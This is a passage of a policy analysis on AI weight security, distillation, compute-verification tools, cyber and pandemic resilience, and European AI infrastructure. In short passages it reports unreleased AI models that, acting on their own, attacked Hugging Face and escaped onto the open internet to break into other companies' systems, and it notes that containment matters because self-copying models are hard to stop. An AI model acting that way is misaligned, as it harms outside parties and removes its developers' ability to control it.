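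Theft could also erase a national lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (the IFP list discussed earlier), Fist, Khan and colleagues say that American models are about 8 months ahead of Chinese ones and that American companies have about ten times as much compute. These companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, partly to stay ahead. A rival that stole the best model would catch up at once, though it would still need chips to run the model and would fall behind again when the next one came out. But if the stolen model could do AI research, the thief could use it to build the model's successors.

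Weights are easier to guard than most trade secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and it is hard to copy them out unnoticed. Research techniques leak much more easily. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A company could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose part of its lead.

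### Five levels of security

RAND's scale defines each security level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires in general |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary cloud services and basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Industry best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Tightly restricted access, close monitoring, two independent layers of defense |
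| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, protection equal to that for top-secret information, eight independent layers |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, describes the kind of attack SL5 is meant to stop as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND claims only that SL5 could "plausibly" stop most such operations. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, much of the money spent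 on going from SL3 to SL5 would be wasted.

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that a government or company could use proven technology to build an SL5 facility for running finished models. Such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

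Developing new models at SL5 is harder, because researchers constantly change their code and training may use several sites. Under the draft standard, each group of machines that handles the weights must stay in one building, and staff must carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training across several sites. They also find that current AI chips lack some of the necessary security features, which take years to develop.

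### Where companies stand in 2026

Leading companies seem to be at about SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. These are outside estimates, and recent lapses suggest the companies' defenses are uneven. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. SL3 is supposed to cover people who misuse legitimate access, though using a model is not the same as copying its weights.

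Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) commits the company to maintaining its "ASL-3" protections. Anthropic has described these as strong enough to stop organized cybercrime groups and corporate spies, a standard that roughly matches SL3. For models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry reach about SL4, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone. It argues that if careful companies held back while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

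Anthropic may already be close to the point where its policy recommends SL4. One trigger is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research, and METR found roughly that at the company this autumn.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. This is an identifiable market failure of the kind a no-regret policy should correct. Governments might also need to act because only they can provide some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence against foreign spies.

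### What a secure data center costs

RAND estimates, as given in the IFP list, that a proof-of-concept secure data center would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. According to Fist and colleagues, RAND is highly confident that the design could protect a model for five years. Spread over that time, the highest estimate comes to $69 million a year. If a stolen model would cost the country $5 billion, the larger center would break even by lowering the yearly chance of theft by about 1.4 percentage points.

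That looks like a good bargain for running finished models, but the figures don't cover training new ones. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030. Securing a campus of that size would cost far more than $345 million, not counting any delay to research.

### Learning from a model without stealing it

A rival can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of requests and training its own model on the answers. This takes only a customer's access, so a company that sells access to its model remains exposed even if its weights are perfectly secure.

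In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) over millions of exchanges, which significantly shortened their development times and cut their costs. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

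Distillation's share of China's progress is less clear, because access to chips matters too. The agencies report that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But according to Fist and colleagues, the White House says that Moonshot also used some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, through cloud services in Thailand. The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are also puzzling. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may account for this, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the details with some caution.

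Fist and colleagues write that stopping distillation could nearly double the American lead, adding about 7 months to the existing 8. They attribute the 7 months to "an industry estimate" without explaining the method. American AI companies have a commercial interest in a high figure, since they want the government's help against distillation. The 8-month lead is also an estimate, based on how far Chinese and open models have trailed in the past. Fist and colleagues give no number of months for weight security, saying only that it would keep China from quickly erasing the lead.

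The remedies for distillation are mostly separate from weight security. The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. Fist and colleagues add that a small model learns less from a large one, so limiting China's access to chips also limits what it can gain from distillation.

### How much time security buys

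Security cannot preserve more of a lead than rivals would need to close it without stealing anything. The average gain is:

months preserved = reduction in the chance of theft × (months rivals would otherwise need − months needed to put a stolen model to use)

Suppose better security lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, and a thief needs one month to get the model running. The 8-, 15- and 24-month gaps below come from Fist and colleagues' estimates, and the 3-month gap is an assumption.

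| Future | Months rivals would otherwise need | Months preserved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Capable open models follow quickly | 3 | 0.6 |
| Present gap | 8 | 2.1 |
| Companies stop distillation | 15 | 4.2 |
| Tighter chip controls work as well | 24 | 6.9 |

In this example, stopping distillation doubles the value of weight security. Expensive protection for the weights makes less sense while rivals can reproduce much of the model's ability by training on its answers.

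A month's lead also matters more when AI advances quickly. At METR's latest rate of growth, an 8-month lead means a time horizon nearly five times as long. If AI stalls, the same lead is mostly a commercial advantage. Security is therefore most valuable if progress is fast and hard to copy. It is least valuable if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models within months, because anyone can then download one instead of stealing it.

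A country's lead in AI shrinks even if no one steals its model weights. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring. Fist and colleagues think training efficiency may be improving tenfold a year or more. At tenfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in a year and $10 million in two. Good security can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but a government needs a plan for using that time.

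On a short timeline, the highest level of security, SL5, may come too late. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Lifland and colleagues think AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. A facility for running models could be ready sooner, and Fist and colleagues suggest moving the most sensitive weights into one in an emergency. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for preparing SL5 as an option the country can use if it becomes strategically important. Work on buildings and chips has to start first because it takes the longest.

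Some benefits of protecting weights don't depend on having a lead. Thiergart argues that security would matter even if China caught up, because rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other's models. Isolation also helps contain the models themselves. After an unreleased OpenAI model, acting on its own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face this year, OpenAI could shut it down because it was still running on OpenAI's servers. A model that had copied its weights elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

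### Could good security hide a dangerous surge?

Marsh agrees that SL5 data centers would greatly reduce theft, but worries that "bad security is kind of like transparency". Outsiders learn about unreleased models partly because employees talk and files leak, and SL5 would prevent most of this. A company could then use a model to build a better one, and so on, for months before anyone outside noticed. This process, which Marsh calls a secret intelligence explosion, would leave enormous power with a few company leaders, and nobody else could check whether the new models were safe.

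Marsh also worries that better security could strengthen the incentive to race. Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to train and earns its developer $500 million for every month it stays ahead. If the developer expects to lead for eight months, it can expect a profit of $1 billion. If it expects a thief to end its lead after four, it can expect to lose $1 billion and has no reason to train the model. Better security would make the investment worthwhile again, much as a patent encourages invention, and that is a drawback if the model is dangerous.

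There is little sign so far that fear of theft holds companies back. They have spent enormous sums while their security was at SL3 or below, levels that by RAND's definition are not meant to stop a capable state. One likely reason is that a foreign thief would not take most of their customers. Fear of theft might do more to deter a government from paying for a national AI project. But a developer that expects to lose its lead might hurry to use it, so weak security could speed up AI development.

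The secrecy objection is more serious, but theft is a poor way to keep the public informed, because a foreign intelligence service that steals a model will not tell Congress what it found. Theft can also give a powerful model to people who could never have trained one and don't care about its safeguards, such as terrorists, and that is dangerous whether or not AI companies are racing.

Governments can get the same information by requiring companies to report it. Fist and colleagues describe several bills that Congress was considering this summer. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed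 up or automate AI research. A third bill would protect whistleblowers. Fist and colleagues point out that existing state laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose a recent case in which an internal model got onto the open internet and broke into other companies' systems.

Reporting duties address only part of Marsh's objection, because a company writes its own reports and can leave out what a leak might reveal. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers would help, but they would mainly inform the American government. Chinese officials still couldn't see inside a secured facility and might assume the worst. Letting them check could weaken the facility's defenses because some verification equipment gives attackers more to exploit, as Fist and colleagues note.

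### The burden on research and staff

Security slows research by making it harder to share code, access models and try new ideas. RAND found its experts especially divided over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit it to the low tens, and others thought this was neither feasible nor justified. Thiergart expects that separating teams as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site. If SL5 slowed research by 10 percent, a developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. In under two years, that would cancel the 2.1 months that security preserves at the present gap.

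*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would pressure it to hurry. This is a good reason for common rules. A rule for every leading American company would spread the burden evenly, although it would not bind companies abroad.

Outside researchers would also lose access, because the draft standard requires anyone examining a protected model's inner workings to do so inside the secure area. Independent safety research would therefore depend even more on the company's permission. A badly written security rule could also prevent developers from publishing weights at all. Whether they should be allowed to is a separate question that depends on how dangerous the model is.

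Employees would give up a good deal of privacy. At SL4, RAND's measures include a ban on unauthorized devices and occasional integrity tests. For the people with the most access, Thiergart and colleagues propose interviews with them and their references, intensive monitoring at work, and restrictions that continue after they leave. Government clearances would be slow, and because many of the engineers are not US citizens, immigrant screening rules would also affect who could do the work. Heavy monitoring might also discourage whistleblowers, unless they could contact inspectors through a channel the company could not monitor.

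### Which level to ask for now

SL3 looks like a no-regret requirement for any company that keeps the weights of a leading model private. Criminals and disloyal employees are a threat in every future, and if AI disappoints, the same measures still protect customers' data and trade secrets. Leading companies are already close to SL3, so the extra cost should be modest. Marsh's objections hardly apply, because SL3 does little to hide a company from a determined state. The government would contribute mainly by providing clear guidelines and independent checks. The think tank FAI found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training.

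The case for SL4 becomes conditional because SL4 affects research. The case is strong for a model that could do much of a company's AI research or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, as long as rivals could not get a similar model within months. A company could begin with its riskiest internal models, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends. These include versions without safeguards and models with access to the systems that train their successors. Other research could then continue under lighter rules.

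An SL5 proof-of-concept facility costing $50 million or less is a low-regret purchase. It would show whether the design works, and intelligence agencies could use it even if AI stalled. Moving all frontier research to SL5 is much riskier. It makes sense only if progress is fast, copying is difficult, and officials can see what is happening inside companies. Congress should therefore pass the reporting and whistleblower rules first. Once the research is at SL5, outsiders will have few other ways to find out what a company has left out of its reports.

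## Are verification tools and stronger defences safer bets than more capacity?

Reporting laws do not show Washington or Beijing what the other country's data centers are doing. IFP and Marsh want the government to develop tools for checking this before an agreement depends on them. IFP also wants more resilience, so that cyberattacks and outbreaks do less damage. Resilience is the safer bet, because hackers and diseases already cause harm, while most of the value of verification depends on an agreement that may never be reached.

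### How the checks would work

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would worry that the other had hidden some chips or was using declared chips for forbidden work.

A chip registry addresses the first worry. Marsh suggests that intelligence agencies start with what they can observe abroad, while the government uses its existing legal powers to collect data at home. IFP would have the Commerce Department gather sales information from chipmakers. A server in a known place can also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds came from at most 300 kilometers away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

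For declared chips, Marsh proposes equipment that lets a data center run models from an approved list but not train new ones. AI companies could then keep earning money during an agreement. Marsh expects they would lobby hard against any deal that made them unplug their chips to prove compliance.

For secure reporting, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and an inspector checks the signature. Nvidia's H100 already has a basic version of this, but Ansari reports that it cannot yet cover work spread over many chips, which includes all leading training runs.

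IFP compares spot checks to tax audits. The operator logs every job, and an inspector has a random sample run again on computers that both sides trust. If 1 percent of the entries were false, re-running 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. An operator could still leave a job out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses that problem by recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a group of machines.

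| Tool | State in 2026 | Proposed backers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Feasible soon, with gaps | Commerce Department, intelligence agencies |
| Conversion to approved models only | No working package yet | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) or CHIPS Act funds |
| Secure reporting by chips | Basic features exist, but a version fit for a treaty needs years of research | Government and industry |
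| Spot checks | Research stage | Government, industry and charities |

### Will the tools be ready in time?

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure way to count a chip's computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. Equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that checking compliance with rules for data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

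Trials of verification tools are still tiny. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first setup with two servers of eight H100 chips each. Huawei's Horinger campus has the equivalent of about 5,000 times as many chips. The trial is well designed, though, because an independent team will try to defeat the tools and the organizers have promised to publish the results even if the tools fail.

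Hidden chips are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data on 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of them to an owner but only 15 percent to a particular site. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can probably find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government that tried to conceal a site might hide a larger one.

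This limit will matter more as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which IFP thinks possible, a model that needs 100,000 of these chips today would need 1,000 in two years. Small hidden sites could then reproduce today's best models years before secure chips were common. Marsh also warns that delay makes a registry harder to build, because the world keeps adding chips and China is learning to make more of its own.

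### A consortium and a Cold War precedent

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI and industry would lead together. The consortium would set deadlines, fund research teams and eventually build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could check. Companies would donate hardware, charities would pay for prizes, and DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund research too far from market for companies to support. The price of hardware is a serious obstacle for universities, because one rack of AI servers can cost more than $3 million and an ideal test cluster tens of millions.

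In the most ambitious contest, teams would each run a small cluster and agree on mock limits. Prizes would go to teams that broke the agreement undetected or proved that another team had broken it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, although IFP admits that no contest can match the effort a hostile state would make.

IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and it calls that estimate optimistic. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a related meeting in May, but the meeting covered evidence about AI systems more broadly. Even if the field is twice as large as IFP estimates, a few good hires would make a noticeable difference.

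IFP cites as a precedent Project Vela, the US program to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The Pentagon began it in 1959, four years before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban. But the treaty left out underground tests, which, according to War on the Rocks, were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs but leave out research that is harder to observe.

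Vela was an American program, and Chinese officials may not trust American tools for checking Chinese chips. IFP acknowledges this but thinks that, at first, speed matters more than foreign support. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, instead explores how the two countries could develop tools they both trust. That would be slower, but a tool has no use in a treaty if the other side rejects it.

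### What if no agreement comes?

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports on talks that could lead to an agreement but do not yet limit anyone's AI. If the talks fail, much of the verification work will have been wasted.

One reply is that the tools have another use now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that location checks and remote inspections could help enforce export controls while testing methods for a later treaty. That is true, but it will not persuade anyone who, like Marsh, doubts that the export controls are a good idea.

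The better reply is that research costs little compared with what it might save. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better tools would let them reopen. If a $300 million research program let data centers provide $100 billion of services during such a pause, it would break even at a 0.3 percent chance that a pause came and the tools were ready.

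This makes verification research low-regret, but it doesn't justify installing the equipment everywhere. Marsh would eventually require new data centers to be ready for fast conversion. It would be better to delay that requirement until the equipment has passed adversarial tests and negotiators know what they want to check.

### Surveillance and control over other people's chips

Stopping new training runs would not stop AI research, because approved models could do some of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers using software to scan all prompts and outputs for forbidden work. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the method would need to cover virtually all the relevant data centers to give much confidence. A government could also use the system to search for political dissent.

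Other methods reveal much less. A power meter can help distinguish training from ordinary use without recording any prompts. IFP also describes an AI inspector that would examine sensitive data, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. But an operator might disguise training as ordinary use or trick the inspector. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it.

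Chips controlled by a remote authority raise a different concern. In one design Ansari describes, a chip's performance would fall to 1 percent of normal when its license expired, and Ansari thinks many countries would refuse to give anyone that kind of power over their computers. The United States already uses access to chips as leverage, and in November it restricted remote use of advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

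Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. Leaving out the off-switch would be simpler, and registries and spot checks do not need one. Foreign buyers might still suspect a hidden off-switch and prefer Chinese chips, so outside experts should be able to inspect the design.

### Repairing software before attackers strike

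Cyber defenses are valuable even if AI never improves again. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, at least eight times the monthly rate in the spring. AI is a suspected factor in many of the cases.

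The British agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This strongly supports basic measures such as prompt updates and secure logins, and suggests that they should come before more ambitious projects.

IFP proposes two such projects. "Operation Patchlight" would spend three years using AI to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software, and would give operators of critical infrastructure free tools and compute. Before 2030, "The Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. IFP argues that Anthropic's Mythos need not have led to government restrictions if critical software had been more secure this year. Better defenses could therefore also reduce the pressure to restrict new models.

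A tool for finding software flaws can be just as useful to an attacker. Even a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on any computer whose owner has not installed the update. But withholding the tools would delay attackers only briefly. In August, IFP expected Chinese organizations to be able to deploy models as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. Defenders are better off starting first, provided they also get the repairs installed. That takes staff, and IFP assigns part of the work to CISA, which is already understaffed.

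Rewriting old code can remove a whole class of flaws at once, but a mistake could break a working system. A hospital or power company needs time to test the new version. A government should begin with the most exposed software and expand to other systems only if the early rewrites are reliable.

### Early warning and stockpiles

IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year looking for new pathogens in samples from travelers, wastewater and patients. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in each sample, so they could detect pathogens that ordinary tests don't cover.

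It is still unclear how much AI helps an amateur make a biological weapon. IFP notes that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have improved since. The early-warning system would justify its cost even without this threat. If a natural pandemic would cost the country $5 trillion and earlier detection would prevent 1 percent of that loss, the system would save $50 billion. It would then break even if the yearly chance of such a pandemic were 0.16 percent, or about one in 600.

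A warning only helps if officials act on it and have the supplies to do so. IFP therefore also recommends stockpiles of respirators and medicines, factories that can quickly start making more, and advance orders for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. It does not estimate their cost. Some supplies expire and idle factories need maintenance, so there would be costs every year. Stockpiles are easiest to justify up to the amount that a natural outbreak would use. Beyond that, their value depends on how likely a deliberate attack is.

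IFP also wants companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their customers. Unlike better sequencing or larger stockpiles, screening might stop an attack before it starts. The drawback is some delay for legitimate researchers.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should compete over what they gain from AI minus the damage it causes. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are inevitable in systems whose parts interact quickly and in complicated ways. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

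Suppose AI is worth $100 billion a year to each of two countries. The first gets the benefits two years earlier but loses $30 billion a year to accidents and misuse, while the second loses only $10 billion. The first is $140 billion ahead when the second starts. The second then narrows the gap by $20 billion a year and catches up after seven years. If the first country lost only $20 billion a year, catching up would take 16 years.

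So resilience can beat speed, but it may need a long time. Jackson's four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits, and vary only the damage. If an early lead lets a country improve its AI ever faster, the slower country may never catch up. If AI disappoints, there is little advantage to win, although a resilient country will still suffer less from the systems it has. Jackson makes a good case for spending on resilience alongside new capacity, but does not show that resilience can replace new capacity.

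### How the costs compare

| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network for checking chip locations | Under $1 million over several years |
| Ideal cluster for testing verification tools | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Early warning of new pathogens | $80 million a year |
| IFP's proposed grid fund | $15 billion to $25 billion over five years |
| CHIPS Act money for factories and suppliers | $39 billion |

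These figures are not fully comparable. Cloud companies would finance the grid fund, and a power line can earn back its cost from customers. The table also leaves out stockpiles and rewriting software, for which IFP gives no total. Even so, the early-warning system would cost less than 3 percent of what the grid fund would raise in a year, so a country can pay for it without giving up new power lines.

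Skilled people are scarcer than money. The same few experts could test models, develop verification tools or help secure a power company's software. While there are so few of them, most of their time should go to cyber defense because the attacks are already happening. But the government also needs to train more verification specialists now, since it could not train enough in the few months before a treaty.

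## Do the same moves hold for countries without leading AI companies?

Most governments have no frontier developer to test, regulate or protect. (Britain is a partial exception, because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.) The number of data centers these governments build barely affects how fast AI advances, so they have less reason to worry about speeding up a race. The main exception is the Netherlands, because chipmakers everywhere depend on ASML's machines.

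A small country also has fewer people to share a fixed cost. Testing a new model, for example, takes as much work in Estonia as in the United States. The $84 million testing office that IFP wants for the United States would cost about 25 cents a year per American, but the same office would cost about $14 per Dane and $60 per Estonian.

Countries without their own developers also have more to lose from being cut off. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, foreign customers lost access, and their governments had no say in the decision. *Europe 2031*, a scenario described in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, warns of what could happen if Europe fails to act on AI and recommends heavy investment in data centers on European soil. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* objects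 that this argument rests on unstated assumptions.

Domestic data centers protect a country against a shortage of computing, but only partly against losing access to the best models. A data center in Spain cannot run a model that its developer has withdrawn, although it could run an open model instead.

### How CFG rates the European versions

Five of CFG's twenty options for Europe correspond to the usual American candidates. None of the twenty is about skilled immigration. The table gives CFG's own wording, lightly shortened.

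| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special compute zones | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical | Moderate |
| Hiring AI experts into government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential | High |
| High-security data centers | Useful | Important | Essential | Valuable | Essential | High |
| Semiconductor leverage | Maintains options | Most valuable | Most valuable | Important | Useful | Moderate |
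| Lower energy dependence | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Valuable | Important | High |

CFG doesn't define these words on a common scale, so it is unclear whether "vital" is stronger than "essential". But its praise is generally weakest for Plateau, the future that matters most for a no-regret claim. Energy is also the only one of the five that CFG considers politically difficult.

CFG doesn't say which options its evaluators flagged as potentially controversial, so a government can't tell whether any of these five is among them. The semiconductor option seems the most likely, because CFG warns that threatening to withhold technology could provoke retaliation or lead other countries to develop substitutes. It also warns that too much public investment in compute could bring poor returns, and that reducing Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers will probably keep consumer prices higher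 than in the United States or China.

### Compute zones need a grid connection

A special compute zone is an area where a government simplifies the rules for AI data centers and their power supply. CFG wants an EU regulation that would require every member state to create these zones. Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, and permits for a data center can take more than four years. New power plants often need five to nine years for permits and a grid connection, so approving the data center faster may not save much time on its own.

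CFG therefore favors the sites of coal plants that are about to close, which often have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Greece is already turning former lignite mines into data-center and solar sites. Reusing these sites is the strongest part of the proposal because a factory or a large battery can use the same connection if AI disappoints, and the government will have spent little, since private companies pay for the buildings.

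Britain is planning AI Growth Zones where the power isn't already available. The government has named zones in Oxfordshire, northeast England, Wales and Scotland, and wants each to have at least 500 megawatts by 2030. But according to Ofgem, the British energy regulator, the queue of large users waiting for a grid connection grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. Britain's peak demand is only about 45 gigawatts. Much of the queue is probably speculative, as in Georgia, but real projects still have to wait behind the rest.

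The British government plans to give the zones priority for grid connections, and in November 2025 it promised them cheaper electricity in places with spare power. The discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, starting in 2027. That makes sense there, because the grid operator often pays Scottish wind farms to switch off when the lines south are full. Priority for connections has a less visible drawback, which is that a factory or housing development may have to wait longer, even if the data center ahead of it never opens.

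Some European researchers oppose this kind of deregulation altogether. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks Europe should not copy the American model because of its consequences for safety. This safety concern is a better argument against training ever larger models in Europe than against reusing a coal plant's grid connection. A government could also limit what companies do in a zone.

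### The gigafactories and their missing budgets

The EU is taking on more of the risk with its AI gigafactories by choosing the projects and promising to buy computing time from them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited bids in July for up to seven sites. EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, expects more than €20 billion of private investment. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) puts the public funding on offer at €10 billion. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites, according to Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026).

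Most of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories has not been committed yet. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

The companies pay to build each site, and public authorities agree in advance to buy some of its computing time. The EU can spend at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment on these purchases. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU would buy up to €510 million of computing time, and if member states only matched that, the public would pay €1.02 billion. If AI disappointed and computing time lost half its value, taxpayers would have overpaid by €510 million. They would lose less than if they had built the whole site, but the purchase would not be a no-regret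 move.

Phased funding limits the risk. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that up to three of the projects can each receive €200 million from the EU in the first phase and another €800 million in the second. If the EU keeps the right to stop after the first phase, it can use what it learns there to decide whether to spend the remaining four-fifths of its money for these sites.

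The call's deadline has already been postponed twice. Bids were originally due on November 12, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the deadline had moved to December 3 after no bids arrived. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies usually submit large bids at the last moment. The second delay is more worrying. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline for one of the two groups of projects was moved on November 5 to February 4, 2027, because member states needed time to approve their share of the money. The deadline for the other group stayed at December 3.

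Under the original schedule, EuroHPC JU would choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites would open within 18 months. Even without further delays, some sites may not open until the second half of 2028, which would be too late on the short timeline of Lifland and colleagues.

The gigafactories also won't make Europe a leader. CFG expects them to have about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to own more than a million by the end of 2025. The chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The rules allow large cloud companies from outside Europe to be major customers, which helps pay for the sites but makes them less useful as insurance. A smaller public purchase, sized to what universities, hospitals and government agencies already need, would be easier to justify if AI progress plateaus.

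### Cheaper power helps everyone else more

In 2023, industrial electricity cost 158 percent more in the EU than in the United States, according to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which CFG cites. This gap matters less for AI than it sounds. Electricity for a data center that has €4 billion of equipment and draws 100 megawatts around the clock would cost €70 million a year at €80 per megawatt-hour, and €181 million at a price 158 percent higher. The difference is €111 million a year, while the equipment costs €800 million a year if it lasts five years.

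Steelmakers and chemical plants are much more sensitive to the price of power. There is therefore a good no-regret case, independent of AI, for power lines between European countries, because they carry cheap surplus electricity to places where power is expensive. Other parts of CFG's energy option are more like insurance. Stockpiling critical materials and maintaining processing plants in Europe cost money every year and pay off mainly if a supplier cuts Europe off.

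### Chip factories and chip leverage

The EU's chip policy has been less successful than the American one. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors judged the EU very unlikely to reach its target of 20 percent of the world chip market by 2030. The European Commission's forecast was 11.7 percent, up from 9.8 percent in 2022. The auditors also warned that the money was concentrated in a few large projects, so a single cancellation could set back the whole sector.

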